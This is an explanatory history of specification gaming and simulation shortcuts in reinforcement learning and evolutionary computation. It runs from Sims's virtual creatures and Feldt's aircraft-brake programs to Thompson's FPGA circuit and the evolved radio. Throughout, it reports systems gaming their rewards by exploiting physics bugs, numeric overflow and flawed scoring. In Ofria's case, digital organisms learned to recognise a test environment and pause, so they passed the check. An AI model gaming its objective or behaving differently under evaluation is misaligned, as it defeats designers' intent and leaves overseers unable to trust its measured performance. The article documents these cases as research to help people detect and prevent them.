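# The history of specification gaming and simulation shortcuts in reinforcement learning research

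## What specification gaming is and why researchers train agents in simulators

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal objective a designer has set for an artificial agent but defeats what the designer intended. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward, a number that the agent collects for its actions. Specification gaming occurs wherever a computer searches by trial and error for whatever scores well. It has appeared in simulated creatures from the 1990s, agents that play video games, robots, and more recently language models that write software. Many documented cases happened inside simulators. The behaviour is a simulation shortcut when its high score depends on a property of the simulator that the intended task does not have.

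Researchers still use simulators because they can repeat a simulated test exactly, which they can rarely do with a real robot. But the simulated task differs from the real one, and agents tend to learn to exploit the differences.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, which here means the simulated arm, the bricks, the physics software that moves them and the code that calculates the score. Every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the agent receives an observation of the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the two bricks. The agent's policy, a neural network, turns that observation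 into an action, a set of nine numbers that control the velocities of six arm joints and three fingers. The simulator computes what happens next, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. In the simplest version of the task, the reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. After 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, the episode ends and another begins with the arm in a new random position.

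Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to raise the expected total

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, and E is an average over starting positions and any randomness along the way. Nothing else enters the formula. Whatever the designer has in mind about a properly stacked brick affects training only so far as the reward code expresses it.

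Evolutionary search runs the same loop of trial and score. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate policies, tries each one in the environment, and copies the better ones with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. The researcher writes a fitness function, perhaps the distance the robot walks before it falls, and the algorithm breeds from the controllers that went farthest. *EvoRL* (2025), a paper on software for evolutionary reinforcement learning, points out one difference: evolution needs only the total reward for the episode and ignores the order in which the rewards came. This difference hardly matters for specification gaming, because a fitness function can miss its designer's intention just as a reward can. The early cases come from evolution because researchers were evolving simulated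 bodies and electronic circuits well before neural networks learned to play video games.

### Two sources of specification gaming

The Lego experiment includes a case of specification gaming. When only the finished stack earned a reward, the agent made no progress on the full task, because an arm moving at random almost never stacks a brick. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. One of their final versions gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for the stack. Some earlier versions went wrong. In one, the code measured the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over.

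Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, explain why flipping the brick scored. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is in the air when the brick lies upside down. Flipping the brick is much easier than grasping, lifting and aligning it. The physics was sound, since a real arm can flip a real brick, and the same code would have rewarded it. The problem was that the reward function rewarded the wrong behavior, as it did in the often-cited case of a boat in a racing game that circled for points and never finished the race.

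Krakovna and colleagues take an example of a different kind of failure from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They class this as exploiting a simulator bug, though their post does not say what the bug was. The environment allowed something that the task does not, and the designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that simulated bodies move more or less as real ones do.

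Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, make the same distinction between flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, and they give a remedy for each. Designers can correct a flawed reward by revising what the agent earns reward for, and an under-constrained environment by fixing bugs or enforcing rules that had been left unstated. Dharna and colleagues call the border between the two "fuzzy", as one of their cases shows. Agents training on battles in the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. They class this as an environment problem because the researchers changed the boundary. They write that the same behaviour would have counted as a reward problem if the researchers had instead subtracted reward for leaving.

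The flipped brick could also be treated as a flaw in the environment, since a designer could have kept the faulty reward and ended the episode whenever a brick turned over. Krakovna and colleagues avoid having to separate the two kinds of flaw by using "task specification" for everything the designer sets up, including the training environment. The distinction doesn't exist for the agent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that discovers a memory error in the program computing its reward and uses it to collect an enormous score. To the agent, they write, this is "simply how the environment works", and as good a way of earning reward as any other.

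The distinction still matters in practice. An agent that flips bricks for reward in simulation would earn the same reward on a real table, so a more realistic simulator would not have helped, but a gait that relies on a physics bug stops working on a real robot.

Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues observe that finding a loophole is a good sign if the designer only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is, and that a stronger algorithm may find intricate loopholes that a weaker one misses. They put the flipped brick on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped to win the game, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds also from DeepMind, addresses this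 by using a separate score to measure what the designers intended. In one world, the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, while a performance score, which it never receives, also deducts 5 points if it leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. Comparing the reward with the performance score exposes the failure. This works because the designers of a toy world know beforehand what can go wrong in it.

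### Why researchers use simulators

The first reason is that training takes so many attempts. Popov and colleagues mention that hundreds of millions of control steps are feasible in simulation. At the Lego arm's rate of 20 steps a second, 100 million steps would take a real arm about 58 days of continuous operation. Their own method, designed to need less data, took up to 10 million steps for the full task. That is nearly six days on one arm or under ten hours on sixteen. A simulator can often run faster than real time, and a laboratory can run many copies in parallel. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about games, which take few resources to run and which their makers have refined over years to teach skills to human players.

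Real data also costs money. The Lego agent's observations included the exact position of each brick, which a simulator already has in memory but a laboratory needs extra equipment to measure. Simulators are safer too, because an agent that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet, a mistake that would ruin only one episode in a simulator.

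Finally, a simulator can return exactly to an earlier state or start from any state the researcher chooses. Popov and colleagues began some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. In another experiment, they began episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The agent then learned the whole task within 1 million steps with only a reward for a finished stack. It no longer needed the smaller rewards for reaching and grasping, which had led to flipped bricks. Control over the starting state can therefore remove one opportunity for specification gaming, at least for researchers who already have a competent controller. A real arm can start from such states too, but a person or another policy has to move it there every time.

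### Reproducibility and realism

Exact resets also let other people check a result. Reproducibility is the degree to which another group can rerun an experiment and get the same result. Realism is the degree to which an environment behaves like the real task it stands for. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 100 simulated tasks for a robot arm, lists both among its design aims and acknowledges that they conflict. Every laboratory has its own robot set-up, which makes results hard to repeat elsewhere. Simulation solves that problem, but methods developed in it may work less well in the real world. James, Ma and colleagues offer a realistic robot model with proper lighting and shadows, but say they cannot claim full photorealism or generally realistic physics.

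*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research at Meta, divides robot benchmarks into three kinds by what each gives up.

- Offline benchmarks use recorded real-world data, for instance to test whether a system can identify an object in a three-dimensional scene. They are realistic in content, easy to repeat and easy to enlarge, but no robot acts, so they cannot show whether a complete system would get a job done.
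- Simulation benchmarks test the complete system and are fully reproducible. They often look unlike the real world, and they model fine contact between robot and object poorly.
- Hardware benchmarks put a real robot in a real room, which Fung and colleagues call the "gold standard". They are slow and small, few are public, and other groups generally cannot reproduce them. Even within one laboratory the robot and its surroundings change over time.

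How much realism a simulation loses depends on the task. For visual navigation, Fung and colleagues report that simulated scores have risen and fallen with real ones. For manipulation, the results are mixed, presumably because success depends more on contact with objects. The Lego task is this kind of manipulation, and Popov and colleagues found good agreement between their simulation and a physical arm, but they did so in initial experiments and gave no figures.

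The HomeRobot Challenge, a competition for household robots, lets entrants develop their methods in simulation and then invites the best entrants to run them on physical robots. Other projects accept policies from outside researchers and test them on their own robots, where either a trained classifier or human judges decide what counts as success. Fung and colleagues consider these efforts to be at an early stage.

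Reproducibility does not protect against simulation shortcuts. If a walking robot slides along the floor because of a physics bug, every laboratory with the same version of the simulator can reproduce the slide and its excellent score. Their agreement confirms the score but doesn't show that the robot can walk. Testing on hardware would expose the slide at once. However, a real arm would still earn reward for flipping a brick if the reward code were wrong, and a second laboratory would find it harder to rerun the experiment and see why.

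### How scattered stories became a record

For a long time, these episodes rarely appeared in print. Researchers who found an agent exploiting a bug fixed the bug and reran the experiment. Lehman and colleagues describe an oral tradition in which researchers shared such stories in their groups, at conferences, and as comic relief in talks, but mostly left them out of published papers. The flipped Lego brick was published, but only in part of a sentence about "unexpected failure cases" and a few moments of video.

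Amodei and colleagues, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, made reward hacking a research topic in 2016 by listing it among five practical problems in AI safety. Most of their examples are hypothetical. An office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, and one rewarded for using up cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. They also argued that such failures have general causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. An agent often cannot observe whether it has achieved its goal, so the reward relies on an imperfect measure. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once an agent optimises it hard, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. More complicated programs have more bugs for an agent to exploit. And because a physical device computes the reward, an agent that gained access to the device could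 tamper with it, a possibility theorists had already studied as "wireheading".

Researchers took a little longer to settle on a term. *AI Safety Gridworlds* used "reward gaming" in 2017. The following year Victoria Krakovna, who later led the DeepMind post, used "specification gaming" in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a blog post announcing a public master list. The broader term suited the list, which was meant to cover evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function as well as agents that hack a reward. She merged separate lists kept by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to send in more examples. Each entry had to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries.

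Lehman and colleagues also published their collection in 2018, using accounts from the people who had done the experiments. They sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 accounts from more than 50 researchers. Two of their four headings match the two sources of specification gaming: "misspecified fitness functions", and "unintended debugging", where evolution exposes an unknown fault in software or hardware. The other two cover results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and results that resemble those found in nature. They describe the selection as greatest hits, so it cannot show how often such results occur, and researchers still disagree about how much anecdotes prove.

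*AI Finds A Way* is the sequel to the 2018 collection and extends the search from evolution to all of machine learning. Its five organisers include Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune, who also helped organise the earlier collection. It contains 26 first-hand accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers, some with further details from the people involved. Twelve of the 26 are listed under reward hacking; others concern superhuman play in games such as Go and poker, the behaviour of large language models, and scientific discovery. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out tests built to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, and prefer cases in which the researchers were trying to do something else.

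## Evolved creatures that exploited errors in physics simulation

Several of the best-known stories in the 2018 collection come from one project by Karl Sims, who worked at the computer maker Thinking Machines. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) showed creatures built from rigid blocks that swam, walked, jumped and followed a light in a simulated three-dimensional world. An evolutionary search had produced both their bodies and the control systems that moved them. Sims also released "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which the creatures cheated in ways he had not expected.

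### How Sims bred bodies and controllers

Sims encoded each creature as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the kind of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far the joint can turn. A connection gives the position, orientation and scale of a child block on its parent. The program builds the body by following the connections from a root node. A node can connect to itself, so one segment description can produce a whole tail. Two connections to the same node can produce a pair of matching legs.

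Each node also contains a smaller graph of "neurons", which the program copies along with the block, so every leg has its own local controller. Sensors measure joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. The neurons combine these signals using functions such as sums, thresholds and oscillating waves, and their outputs set the forces at the joints. Sims limited each joint's strength in proportion to the cross-sectional area of the blocks it joined, while a block's mass grew with its volume, so small parts were strong for their weight, as they are in nature.

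A typical population had 300 creatures. Each spent perhaps ten seconds of simulated time being tested and received a fitness score. The top fifth survived and produced offspring to replace the rest, with the best scorers producing the most. About 40% of offspring had one parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two parents. Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

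Sims used short fitness functions. He scored walking by horizontal speed and swimming by the speed of the centre of mass, measured by the greatest distance from the starting point so that swimming in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to the last part of the test, because otherwise a creature could score well with one push at the start.

### Tall bodies that fell over

Sims had hoped his creatures would travel on land using limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel farther. If a rigid tower 10 metres high topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres a second over a ten-second test. Toppling requires no controller, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much.

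The simulated physics was correct here, as it was for the flipped Lego brick, so Sims changed the test rather than the simulator. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. Any tower fell during this period, so it had no stored energy left to use when scoring started.

Peter Krcah, who later bred jumping creatures on a different simulator, ran into the same problem twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored how far the block that had started nearest the ground rose above its starting position. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten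 times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The score still measured the foot's height because the foot had been lowest at the start. If Krcah had measured whichever block was lowest at each moment, the somersault would have scored almost nothing.

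### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

The swimmers' shortcut did depend on faulty physics. A simulator calculates the forces on a body at one instant and the accelerations they produce. It then turns those accelerations into movement by advancing time in small steps, a procedure called numerical integration. Sims began with the Euler method, the simplest way to do this. In its explicit form, the method assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their starting values throughout each step.

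A mass on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and w its angular frequency, so that its acceleration is −w²x. With a time step h, explicit Euler gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

new E = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (hw)²) E

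since the two terms containing xv cancel. A real spring of this kind keeps its energy for ever. The simulated one gains a fixed fraction at every step, wherever it is in its swing. The gain compounds like interest:

| Angular frequency w (per second) | Step h (seconds) | Steps in one second | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 times the start |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.70 times |
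| 20 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 times |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.105 times |

At w = 1, the spring takes about six seconds per swing, and an error of 1% a second is hard to see. At w = 10, or about 1.6 swings a second, energy grows 2.7-fold in one second. A step ten times shorter reduces the growth to 10.5% but takes ten times as much computation. Over a time T, energy grows by a factor of roughly exp(hw²T), so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent, and the step must be four times shorter to compensate.

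This fits what happened to Sims. Lehman and colleagues report that the Euler method worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy they gained drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The figures in the table are only an illustration, because a swimmer is more complicated than a spring and the simulated water took some energy away, but they do explain why the twitches were fast. The parts were probably small because small parts were strong for their weight and could change direction more quickly.

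Sims could have kept the Euler method and shortened the step, but a better method takes less computation for the same accuracy. The simulator he eventually described in print used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. Even the standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, with a fixed step, is far more accurate than Euler. For the spring with w = 10 and h = 0.01, it needs four force calculations per step instead of Euler's one. The spring then loses about 1.4 millionths of its energy in a second, and because the error removes energy, a creature can't gain from it.

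Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He thought this was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics model, though not necessarily a practical one.

### Free energy from collisions

Simulators can also create energy by mistake when objects collide. Because simulated time advances in steps, two objects can overlap before the program detects that they have touched. Many simulators then push them apart with a stiff temporary spring. If each step has length h, a block moving at speed s can sink a distance sh into the ground between checks. A spring of stiffness k then holds energy ½k(sh)² that nothing in the simulated world supplied. This energy grows with the square of the step length, so a step ten times longer allows a hundred times as much.

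Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues compare them to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Sims patched the code, and his published simulator shortened a time step whenever a new overlap would have exceeded a set tolerance. With these exploits gone, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

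In a later case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It gave shorter steps to robots with more cells, on the assumption that they would be less stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which received long steps and were therefore simulated less accurately. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. In response, Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the formula for the time step.

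Commercial game software had similar faults. In NERO, a 2005 game, players train teams of robots that evolve during play, and can place walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers blocked the bug, the robots walked around the walls. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents later exploited contact errors in a newer physics engine.

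### Feldt's aircraft brakes

Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming, a technique for evolving computer programs, in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998). He wanted many different programs for one job, so that if one failed the others could outvote it. The job was to stop an aircraft on a runway after it hooked onto a cable attached to two drums of tape. The program adjusts the brake pressure on the drums after every 10 metres of cable.

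A good program had to stop aircraft within 335 metres, for masses of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrival speeds of 30 to 100 metres a second. It also had to keep the cable force below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity, and the force at the aircraft's hook within a limit. The simulator added penalties for breaking these limits, and a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected this to take many generations. Lehman and colleagues recount that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. A force of zero puts no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score for braking that would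 have destroyed a real aircraft.

Feldt's own earlier account, in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), differs in one detail. Feldt writes that the programs got their perfect score by outputting "NotANumber", a special value for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity, at a crucial step. The two accounts may well describe the same fault, because the experiment ran in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, and further arithmetic can turn infinity into NotANumber.

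The second version also explains how an aircraft with no braking force could avoid the heavy penalty for running past the 335-metre limit at full speed. In Java, any test of whether NotANumber is greater than some limit returns false. If the scoring code tested whether the aircraft had gone too far or the cable force was too high, both tests would have returned false.

Feldt corrected the fault, checked the simulator again for similar ones and restarted the experiment. The results were then much less impressive. He ran the search 80 times, each time evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 landings, the worst failed 3,609, and the average was about 1,300.

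*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) analysed 400 programs from a follow-up experiment using the repaired simulator. The programs tended to brake light, fast aircraft too hard or stop heavy, fast ones too late, and some did better on one problem at the expense of the other. None exceeded the limit on cable force, and Feldt suggested that the designers might manage with a weaker, cheaper cable. That conclusion would have been worthless before the simulator was repaired. It would still need checking on a real brake, because the repaired simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape.

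In the 1998 paper, Feldt called the software that evaluates the programs a "single point of failure", because one error in it affects every program the search produces. He later used this effect in a prototype, described in his 2002 thesis, that evolves tests for human-written software to show its developers behaviour they did not expect.

### Models that left out what experts knew

Some simulations allowed solutions that any expert would have rejected. William Punch worked with physicists to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The fitness score came from the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. After the physicists patched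 the model, the search found very low energies by breaking another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues describe two similar cases. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard measure from geology as the score. The search found layouts that scored very highly, but a specialist dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept. In these cases the model was adequate for the ordinary designs people had used it for, but the search went far outside them.

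### Strange results that obeyed the physics

Some creatures behaved unusually without exploiting an error. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved ways of walking for a simulated six-legged robot, so that a real one could switch to a new gait after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that there would be none in which the feet never touched it. But the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

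In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long, which led them to discover that the change had disabled the arm's main motor. The scores alone would not have revealed the bug, because the arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

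### Repeating a wrong result exactly

Sims could replay a twitching swimmer from the same starting state with the same random numbers and see the same impossible speed each time. This helped in fixing the simulator, because a researcher could patch it, run the same creature again and check whether its advantage was gone.

A creature's evolution was harder to repeat than its behaviour. To keep all his processors busy, Sims started each new generation before the slowest tests had finished, and left out the creatures still being tested. Small differences in timing could change which creatures were left out, so a second run with identical settings might have produced different creatures.

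Changing the simulator slightly is a better check for such exploits than repetition. A swimmer that relies on integration error slows down when the time step is shorter, while a good paddling stroke works about as well as before. Testing the creature in an independently written simulator is stricter still, although the second simulator will have its own faults. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe how they and others rebuilt Sims's work on ordinary PCs. They show how to use off-the-shelf physics engines for it and also point out deficiencies.

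As an easier safeguard, Lehman and colleagues recommend watching the simulated solutions regularly. Krcah's scores looked like a breakthrough until he did so. Lehman and colleagues also advise researchers to examine their own set-up as an adversary would, asking how an agent could exploit each design decision.

Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat, but they always alternated food and poison. The best networks ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

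Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When he switched to random inputs like those of the main environment, some organisms evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying, so a share of them always passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates within the main environment and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

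## Circuits evolved on real hardware

Sims and Feldt repaired their simulators after evolution exposed the faults. Other researchers used no simulator and scored every candidate on a physical device. This avoids the reality gap, the loss of performance when a solution found in simulation runs on a real system. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a chip that could tell two tones apart. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes transistor circuits that were supposed to generate a steady signal, some of which instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Both experiments produced circuits whose high scores depended on physical conditions the researchers had not meant to include.

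### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by writing new settings to its memory. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had a square grid of 4,096 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell applied a simple logic function to signals from its four neighbours and passed signals on to them. Eighteen bits set a cell's function and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

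The input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Telling the tones apart is easy for a circuit with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the wave, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

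The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, while an electronic integrator added up the output voltage. If A is the total for the five 1 kHz tones and B the total for the five 10 kHz tones, then

fitness = |k₁A − k₂B| / 10

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones, regardless of which tone produced the higher voltage. Thompson had tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, but those experiments failed because small improvements did not raise the score.

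Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ less than 1% apart to close a loophole. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output earned a small score, and the search could not get past such circuits. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants that gave these circuits a score of zero.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit's output had a shape that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as his final result. The experiment lasted two to three weeks,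 mostly because each test took five seconds.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1 and left them that way if performance did not fall. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and several of those 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these, in the top-left corner, caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely degraded performance. That cell's own output was not connected to anything, but two working signals passed through the cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

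Each cell of an FPGA is a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Engineers can treat it as a logic gate only if they follow certain design rules, such as using a clock to control any loops in the circuit. Thompson imposed no such rules because he wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could do.

He later investigated the timing with Paul Layzell. They found no activity in the circuit while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Bird and Layzell attribute this to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in wires and transistors. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The analysis also helped explain the role of the unconnected cells, which lay beside or on the paths of signals whose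 delays were critical. Holding these cells fixed probably changed those delays.

The tone discriminator is a doubtful case of specification gaming, since it distinguished the tones and Thompson had hoped for an unconventional design. But an engineer would normally expect a design to work on any chip of the same model, and the score did not require that.

### Other temperatures and other chips

The chip's temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31.2 °C it output a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around the two test tones.

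Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. For a small part of the time, the output dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot, and jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone when it was cold. The circuit had no time reference except the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson's measurements suggest it was less fragile than that.

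Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse when its 1,800 bits were copied exactly to a second chip of the same model, whose silicon had small manufacturing differences from the first.

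### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell built a board of programmable analogue switches that could connect plugged-in components in any combination. In the radio experiment, the components were ten transistors, and the goal was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell left capacitors out because large ones are hard to build into a chip and add to the cost when placed outside it. Thompson's circuit had suggested that evolution could find another source of timing.

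Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation confirmed this, so Layzell also rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

where a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency and k a constant. The first term rewards any signal at all. The ratio of the lowest frequency reading to the highest rewards steadiness, and the last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly 25 kHz. At 60 Hz or below, a circuit received only a. Layzell chose this limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so he had anticipated one kind of electrical interference.

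After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The score therefore covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz signal.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

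Early in the search, a circuit that amplified noise scored higher than a silent one, so selection favoured amplifiers. Some of these used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit sensitive to very weak signals in the air. Holding a hand near the board raised the output voltage of many of the circuits that failed to oscillate.

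Once the amplified signal exceeded 10 millivolts, the equipment could measure its frequency, and the rest of the formula began to affect the score. If the 20 readings ranged from 24.5 to 25.5 kHz and averaged 25 kHz, the last bracket would be at its maximum and the steadiness ratio would be 24.5 ÷ 25.5, or 0.96, so the circuit would earn 96% of the highest possible score for frequency. If the signal drifted to 15 kHz a few milliseconds later, the score would stay the same because the measurement had ended. The formula also had no term that depended on whether the circuit had generated the signal itself.

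Dharna and colleagues describe the resulting score as near-perfect, while Bird and Layzell say only that it was high. The radios must have lost some points for amplitude, since the real oscillators produced a signal at least twice as strong, but how many they lost depends on how the terms in the score were weighted.

Like the extra rewards for the Lego-stacking arm, the reward for noise was meant to give the search somewhere to start. It also gave the search an easier way to score. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the unstable frequency, but each test took only about 8 milliseconds, and measuring for a full second would have made the search more than a hundred times slower. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell describes his reaction to the result as "a mixture of respect and humor" and compares the circuit to a child who solves a common problem in an original way.

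### Soldering irons and oscilloscopes

In earlier experiments, Layzell had also found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. Current had been flowing to ground through the oscilloscope, and a simulation worked when it included a resistor in the oscilloscope's place.

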